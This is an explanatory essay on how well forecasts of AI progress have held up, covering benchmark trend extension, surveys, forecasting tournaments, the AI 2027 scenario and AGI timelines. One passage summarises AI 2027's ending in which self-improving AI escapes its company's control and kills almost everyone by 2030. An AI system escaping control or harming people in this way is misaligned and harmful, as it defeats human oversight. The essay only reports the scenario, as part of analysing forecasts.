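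A forecaster can set a range by applying the same method to earlier years and measuring how far off it was. A 90% range should be wide enough to have contained about nine in ten of the past outcomes. When there are too few past years for this, the forecaster can use the scatter of individual models around the trend line and the uncertainty in the line's slope, which is how Epoch AI calculates its ranges. Both methods assume that the trend will continue, so the final range should be somewhat wider than the calculated one.

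The last step is to adjust for changes that the past data can't show. At the start of 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest task horizon at 50% success that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by year's end. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because progress might have sped up. Recording the unadjusted figure as well lets forecasters check later whether such adjustments help.

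### A back-test on the Epoch index

A back-test makes a forecast for a date that has already passed, using only what people knew beforehand. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025, and it scored 154.7 on the Epoch index. Two days earlier, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, a page of regularly updated figures, gave a growth rate of 15.5 points a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 18. Rounding the rate to 15 and extending it for 266 days gives

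154.7 + 15 × 266/365 = 165.6.

GPT-6 Astra came out on the last of those days, September 3, 2026, and scored 167. The forecast was 1.4 points too low, which is about five weeks of progress. The table shows the forecasts that other growth rates would have produced.

| Growth assumed | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 154.7 | 12.3 too low |
| 8 points a year (the rate before April 2024) | 160.5 | 6.5 too low |
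| 13 points a year | 164.2 | 2.8 too low |
| 15 points a year | 165.6 | 1.4 too low |
| 18 points a year | 167.8 | 0.8 too high |

Extending the recent trend clearly beat both "no change" and the older trend. But we can't learn much about the method from an error as small as 1.4 points, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by about a point. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in the September 2026 edition. ProPakistani reported 161 for Claude Fable 5 when it took the lead, and the September edition has 162.5. That edition puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, with a 90% range of 153.0 to 157.2, and starting from that score would have raised the forecast to 166.0.

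A back-test from a year earlier was less accurate. In December 2024 the record-holder was OpenAI's o1, with a score of 142.7 in the September 2026 edition. The record had grown by 9.3 points a year since GPT-4 in March 2023. Extending that rate to December 11, 2025 gives 151.9, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1. The error of 3.2 points is more than twice as large as in the first test, because reasoning models had sped up progress and the older data still lowered the estimated growth rate. This test slightly overstates the method's accuracy because it uses scores that Epoch AI calculated later.

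On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the index would reach 169 by the end of 2026. She started from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 and noted that the record was growing by 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, reaches 169.9 on December 31, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.3. GPT-6 Astra was already at 167 in September, and TecAdmin reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November. Cotra's forecast will probably be close, and is more likely to be too low than too high.

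The same method adds 14 or 15 points to GPT-6 Astra's 167, giving a forecast of 181 or 182 for September 2027. If the whole industry has sped up as much as METR estimates that Anthropic has, the score would be in the mid-190s. A range of about 175 to 195 seems reasonable, extending further above the central forecast than below it. A forecaster should replace the 167 with the newest score before relying on these figures.

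### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that sharply raised two of the starting values. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
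|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
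| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though partly by luck. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 were generally well below the outcome and those made after it were generally somewhat above, so the combined median fell in between. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 19%. On RE-Bench, the outcome was Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems. A stronger result from another model would have made the forecast too low.

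Cybench had the least accurate forecasts of the five benchmarks. Scores rose by 47 percentage points, while the median forecast was a rise of only 27. Few respondents explained their answers, but some of those who did hadn't looked at the past trend and just thought the problems were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. Forecasters have to predict both what models can do and what their makers will report, and with any benchmark it's easy to adjust heavily for the second with very little evidence.

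The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They argued that reasoning models suit programming tasks, that companies were working hard on this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the midpoint. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that the best score had stopped at 81%.

The last column shows how well respondents judged their own uncertainty. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and somewhat over a third gave a valid one. On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, which matches the 80% target almost exactly. This is limited evidence of good calibration, because everyone forecast the same five outcomes and one surprise could make most of them wrong at once. The figure for OSWorld may be slightly off, because Epoch AI revised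 the outcome upwards after publishing its analysis. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome.

### Why the revenue forecast was half the true figure

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. AI Digest gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024, the three companies' actual total was about $6.4 billion.

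The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure that respondents saw. If they had seen the correct figure of $6.4 billion and expected the same growth, they would have forecast about $22 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, to $30.4 billion. Under that assumption, the two mistakes contributed about equally: the outdated starting value made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.36, and underestimating growth made it too low by a further factor of 1.40.

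Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but it doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. Cotra, who came third in the survey, did confuse the two, but she later realised that this probably hadn't affected her answer of about $17 billion, because she had multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected.

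Cotra forecast $110 billion for the end of 2026 and described this as roughly a fivefold increase. But $110 billion is about 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be more than $150 billion. Writing the starting value, the growth factor and the result separately makes such slips easy to catch.

### Why benchmarks were easier than effects

AI companies often train their models in skills that well-known benchmarks measure, but they can't choose how many customers will pay or what the public will worry about. Forecasters also had less data on outcomes other than benchmark scores. Companies and researchers publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model, while revenue figures for private companies come out irregularly and often late.

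Public concern was hard to forecast for another reason. The question counted only people who named technology as the country's most important problem, so growing worry about AI wouldn't show up if people were even more worried about the economy. Cotra would rather track where AI ranks among the problems people name, but knows of no regular poll that does so.

Some of the difference comes from the units. A score that starts at 35% can rise by at most 65 points, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate it. Revenue has no such limit, and errors about its growth compound. The benchmark forecasts were better, but by less than comparing percentages with billions of dollars suggests.

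AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Respondents had underestimated how much models could help non-experts make dangerous weapons. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

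The participants were not typical of AI experts or of the public. AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would be extremely bad for humanity. One might expect such a group to overestimate AI in general, and it did overestimate public concern, which makes its low forecast for revenue more surprising.

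These forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but their results don't help much in deciding whether such machines will arrive before or after 2030. Respondents who expected them after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who expected them sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading of the results would put the world on track for the forecasters' 2030 date as well.

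AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran a survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. It again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and it will show whether forecasters have corrected their expectations for revenue.

### Yearly predictions without a trend line

Many one-year forecasts concern events that have no trend to extend, such as a new law or a company takeover. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest public record of such forecasts. It publishes up to ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of the 69 graded since 2018, by its own count, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half. The latest set did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

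In the reports up to 2024, predictions about what AI companies would do scored 75% with half credit, while those on investment and on geopolitics scored 38% each. The authors say they often got the direction right but the timing wrong. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They counted this as a miss in 2024, though they say it later came true.

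We can't tell from this record how skilled the authors are, because they don't attach probabilities to their predictions. A 48% success rate would be excellent if such events happened a quarter of the time, but poor if they happened two thirds of the time. The authors say that most of their predictions are about unlikely events. That is plausible for many of them, but others were that little would change, such as the prediction that Nvidia's competitors would fail to weaken its position much.

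The authors also grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model they counted as a hit had about a fifth as many parameters as the record-holder and scored 89.5% to its 90.9%. Readers can spot the generous grading because the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every prediction with its verdict and the reason for it. But one of the nine predictions still open consists only of the words "AGI 2027", so the authors will have to decide later what it meant.

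### A panel that expected less than the trend

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts could extend METR's chart when they forecast the best task horizon at 80% success for the end of 2026. The best horizon in April was 1.5 hours, so their median forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every 216 days. This is slower than METR's slowest estimate, a doubling every 196.5 days, which would give 3.7 hours by December 31. The faster rates since 2023 and 2024 would give 5.8 and 11 hours. METR calculated these rates for 50% success, so they may not apply exactly at 80%.

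The Forecasting Research Institute reported a record of 3 hours and 6 minutes for May 8, set by a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The rise to that record already covered 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year. The starting value was part of the problem, because the record stays flat until METR publishes a result for a better model, then jumps. Forecasters should therefore check whether companies already have stronger models that METR hasn't yet added.

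### When the measure stops working

Trend extension also fails when a benchmark no longer measures what it used to. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other companies do the same. Progress on the benchmark had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the benchmark itself.

Its researchers took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In roughly another fifth, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

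That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84%, which is not far above the 80.9% at the end of 2025 and is below the survey's median forecast of 88%. So the respondents may have been right about how fast programming ability would improve and still overestimated the score. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws explained the result, because earlier analyses put the error rate at only 5% to 10%.

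Models could exceed this ceiling because they had seen some of the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies use public code for training. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or solutions word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore mean that a model was better at programming or that it remembered more of the test, and extending the trend would have predicted some mixture of the two.

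Epoch AI now labels the SWE-bench Verified benchmark "Flawed". It also made a major change in February 2026 to the software it uses to run the benchmark, so its scores from before and after that month aren't directly comparable. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of that benchmark's tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change at any time.

Someone writing a one-year question can prepare for this by naming the version of the benchmark, who must run it, and a second measure to use if nobody publishes a score. A forecaster can also allow for the problem in the forecast. Cotra's 20th percentile for METR's 50% task horizon was 15 hours. For her 80th percentile, she wrote that the horizon would be too long for METR to measure accurately, and probably about 40 hours in reality.

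## Forecasting several years ahead

Few forecasts of AI progress are old and precise enough to grade after several years. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts.

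By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute published the grades in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
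| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But the four results are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because they all came from underestimating how fast language models would improve.

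The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they do not underestimate every technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

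Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat either of two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, and there was weak evidence that the median beat "nothing changes", but not that it beat the trend rule.

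### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Every correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero. With only 38 questions, and only some of them about AI, the comparison could have missed a modest link. Still, these results can't be used to decide whose view of 2100 to believe.

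In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gives some reasons why skill on short questions might not carry over to long ones. He suggests that people who practise on short questions learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, a habit that helps over six months and may hurt over ten years. Short records also reward people who ignore rare events. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that ten years pass without one, and in that case a forecaster who said 0% every year has a better Brier score than one who correctly said 2%.

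Forecasts several years ahead also depend on who makes them. Sempere notes that his group, Samotsvety, had good short-term records too, but expected more from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

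### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

An older set of forecasts looked remarkably good in 2023. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The blogger Scott Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the experts' median date was too early for six milestones and too late for another six. They had expected AI to write a passable high-school history essay in 2023, and he judged that it could do so that year. The only thing they had been 90% sure of that didn't happen was AI beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

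About half of the milestones weren't due yet in 2023. The more serious problem is that the forecasts were too late when Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the experts had put four to ten years away. They even predicted that AI wouldn't play poker at a champion's level until 2027, although it had done so in 2019.

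Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for a task that seemed hard but possible, rather than estimating a date. Someone who does this in 2016 answers 2022, and someone who does it in 2022 answers 2028. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first forecast looks much more accurate than the second, although neither person knew anything about the date.

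The two surveys allow a rough test of this idea. The experts' dates would have moved six years later between surveys if they always predicted that milestones were the same number of years away, and would have stayed the same if they were estimating dates and learned nothing new. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two. The order in which the experts expected tasks to be achieved also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at about 0.1 to 0.2.

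Some of the most distant expert forecasts now look far too late. In 2016 the median expert expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, already speak of AI as having automated maths. That may be an exaggeration, but the 2066 forecast was probably decades too late.

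### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

A survey gives a date for each milestone but not the steps between them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, tried to fill in those steps in his August 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress from 2022. He expected companies to turn language models into chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He was too cautious about Diplomacy, a board game that requires players to negotiate. In his story AI matched human experts in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a system that ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. The essay has no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it, and readers can easily remember the correct predictions and forget the rest.

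*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a second scenario, with many more numbers. It begins in mid-2025 with AI assistants that impress people but often fail. By early 2026, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with AI's help as it would with people working alone. In early 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has nearly automated programming, and China steals its best model. AI systems then improve themselves until, by the end of 2027, they are far better than the best people at every mental task. The scenario has two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and the AI has killed almost everyone by 2030, and another in which the company slows down and keeps control of the AI.

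The date in the title of AI 2027 caused a lot of confusion. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but it wasn't their median. The two can differ a lot when the possible dates stretch far into the future. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with the authors' newer medians, which made the forecasts appear to have moved back more than they had.

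The year was also partly left over from an earlier draft. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong in its details, even if the main events are right. Lifland remembers giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future either. In his example, something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely option will never include it, yet there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.97³³) that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end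 of 2027.

### How its authors graded 2025

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the result as a speed, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, roughly a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

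Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The authors averaged the results within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and the authors didn't want it to count for nearly half of the grade. That is a sensible reason, but the headline figure depends on a choice they made after seeing the results.

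The scenario's rapid improvement begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. Dividing these times by 0.65 to adjust for the slower pace gives 32 and 51 months, so the rapid improvement would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. Faster progress accounts for only part of the rise, because the project had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The SWE-bench Verified prediction had been one of the worst misses, so removing it probably raised the estimate.

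The task-horizon forecast shows why a grader should keep the original version. METR's 80% task horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the April 2025 model. But the public graph contained an error, and the horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace that graph showed. The 1.04 figure is the better test of the model, but the forecast that readers saw should be graded at 0.66.

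Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up. AI agents could book a trip but didn't become widely popular as assistants, while programming agents spread quickly. The authors had expected the leading US company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now put the gap at zero to two months. They also got mid-2026 wrong, when the scenario has the Chinese government bring the country's AI projects together and make computing power a priority. They don't think this has happened. Their worst numerical error was in predicting how much the public would worry about AI.

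### What an early grade can show

The forecasters' grades are good evidence that they understood 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2027. The early part of the scenario mostly continues trends that were already visible. The later part depends on AI speeding up its own development, and hardly any of the 2025 predictions tested that.

Suppose the task horizon doubles in four months. One forecaster expects every later doubling to take four months too, and another expects each to take 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the first expects the horizon to be 8 times as long and the second expects it to be 10.4 times as long. METR can't measure task horizons precisely enough to distinguish these. After three years, the first expects growth of 512 times and the second about 3.8 million times. The second forecast reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months, which is the first doubling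 time divided by the fraction by which each doubling shortens (4/0.1). If each doubling took only 1% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 400 months, or about 33 years.

Lifland expects something like ever-faster doubling of the task horizon, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its horizon. He admits that it's very hard to estimate how quickly the doublings should shorten. In the model published with *AI 2027*, he gave a 45% probability to steady doubling, 45% to shortening doublings and 10% to slower growth.

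The scenario's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how quickly an "on pace" grade can go out of date. A typical path at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% task horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by December 31. The record that METR added in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes. To reach 120 hours by the end of the year, the horizon would have to double about every 45 days, roughly twice as fast as METR's fastest estimate. The authors wrote that even with a full year of extra data, it would be hard to be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether the rapid improvement would begin in 2027.

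Grading a forecast early is most useful when the forecast is doing badly. If AI agents had made no progress in 2025, the 2027 date would have been almost impossible.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* contains a long record of the group's changing forecasts. The table shows the two authors' median forecasts for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the older medians are reconstructed from looser statements.

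| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | not known |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The dates moved later during 2025 for several reasons. Kokotajlo mentioned a slowdown in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and later wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's group corrected errors in its forecasting model, and he lowered his estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers.

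In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed direction and shortened its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had stayed on the faster trend in METR's results since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut his estimate of the task horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. The second change is a judgement about what the measurements mean, and someone looking at the same chart could reasonably have disagreed.

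Forecasters should change their forecasts when they learn something new, but the direction of the next change should be hard to predict. If Kokotajlo already expected to move his date earlier next month, he should move it today. Lifland's record from 2021 to April 2025 is suspicious in this respect, because his median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being towards earlier dates would have been only about 3%. He may have been correcting too little each time, though a run of real surprises could have had the same effect.

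The forecasts also changed in meaning. Until August 2026, the group hadn't decided whether to forecast what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, and some members assumed the second. They now all assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a date forecast in August isn't quite comparable with one forecast in January.

In November, after METR reported that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had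 been saying for months.

### The range of AGI forecasts today

The table sets out some well-known forecasts. All the dates are medians except Anthropic's.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
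| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus, harder question, July 2026 | AI that answers expert questions, passes programming interviews and assembles a Lego set | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, easier question, July 2026 | AI that passes the SAT (a US college entrance test), interprets ambiguous sentences and plays video games | August 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about mid-2033 |
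| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | The same | about mid-2029 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | late 2026 or early 2027 |

The institute's two median dates assume that most of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and would be later without that assumption. Both Metaculus questions also require the AI to pass a Turing test by convincing judges that it is human. OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher isn't in the table because it is a goal, not a forecast.

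### Definitions and models

Some of this disagreement disappears when forecasters use the same definition. In 2016 Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways that she meant to be equivalent. The median answer was 2061 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2138 for automating every occupation.

The gap is still there in newer surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. It reports that in the 2023 survey the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. That is 69 years later than the respondents' date for machines that outperform people at every task. Some of the gap may reflect the time businesses would need to put the machines to work, but 69 years is hard to explain that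 way. Many respondents had probably never thought the question through.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same definition and can run the same model, yet their April medians were four years apart. In 2021 their medians were about 31 years apart. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

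A simple model from the August update shows where such gaps come from. It forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Let u be how many times faster programmers work with AI today, U the speed-up at which the company would make that choice, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles. Then

months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

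Kokotajlo's median estimates of u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 give 21 months, or spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time (d) of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. His rough lower bound for today's speed-up (u) was 1.04, from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and using it would push the date back to spring 2030. The three dates span two and a half years, although they all use the same definition.

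The group also made forecasts from the task horizon and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results as they chose, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased.

People can also agree on future test scores but disagree about what those scores mean, and better forecasts of the scores won't settle that disagreement. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks leave out most of what matters. It describes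 this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that expects AGI later.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic's date is the first in the table that anyone will be able to check. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to make this prediction precise enough to test. It took "powerful AI" to mean an AI that could do all or nearly all of three kinds of work without people: AI research, remote scientific research at most laboratories, and most office jobs that can be done remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

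Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance. It thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, but that the predicted date required progress far faster than the trend. So that people could check the prediction before the deadline, it worked backwards from March 2027 and listed what they should expect to see on the way.

| By | What AI should be able to do inside the company |
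|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day; engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Usually complete two-week tasks; engineers work almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Usually complete tasks that take many months; engineers work about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Do all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Do all or nearly all AI research |

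The prediction will probably fail, though the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, which falls short of what the table requires in March. Anthropic's systems may do better, and the two kinds of task may not be comparable, but OpenAI's result is a long way from finishing months of work alone. Anthropic's staff estimated in an April survey that AI made them about 4 times as fast at programming, which is ahead of the table. But people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, so the completion rates deserve more weight.

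The 6% is also out of date. Redwood Research expected the trend to reach an 80% task horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's record passed 3 hours in May. Progress was faster than the trend that made Redwood Research doubtful, though still much slower than its table required.

### Forms a long-range forecast can take

A long-range forecast is most believable when it gives probabilities for several dates. Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, gave AI a 60% chance of replacing a company's programmers by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model had put the chances at 70% and nearly 90%, but he lowered them because he thought the model was overconfident and might have missed something. This change doubled the chance of a date after January 2035 from about 10% to 20%.

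The range won't necessarily narrow as the years pass. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it should, on average, become more certain with another year of data. But it may become less certain if AGI starts to look further away, because the probability then spreads over many more years.

A conditional forecast is useful when a decision could change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the dates would change under different policies, since a government can't learn from a single probability how its choices would affect the outcome. But the government will adopt only one of those policies, so nobody can grade the forecasts for the others.

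A scenario can show how events might follow from one another, which a list of dates can't. It should be labeled as one possible future and state how likely its main events are. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly out of concern that a single ending would look too confident. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note to its front page explaining that 2027 had only been the most likely year. The note would have been more useful at publication.

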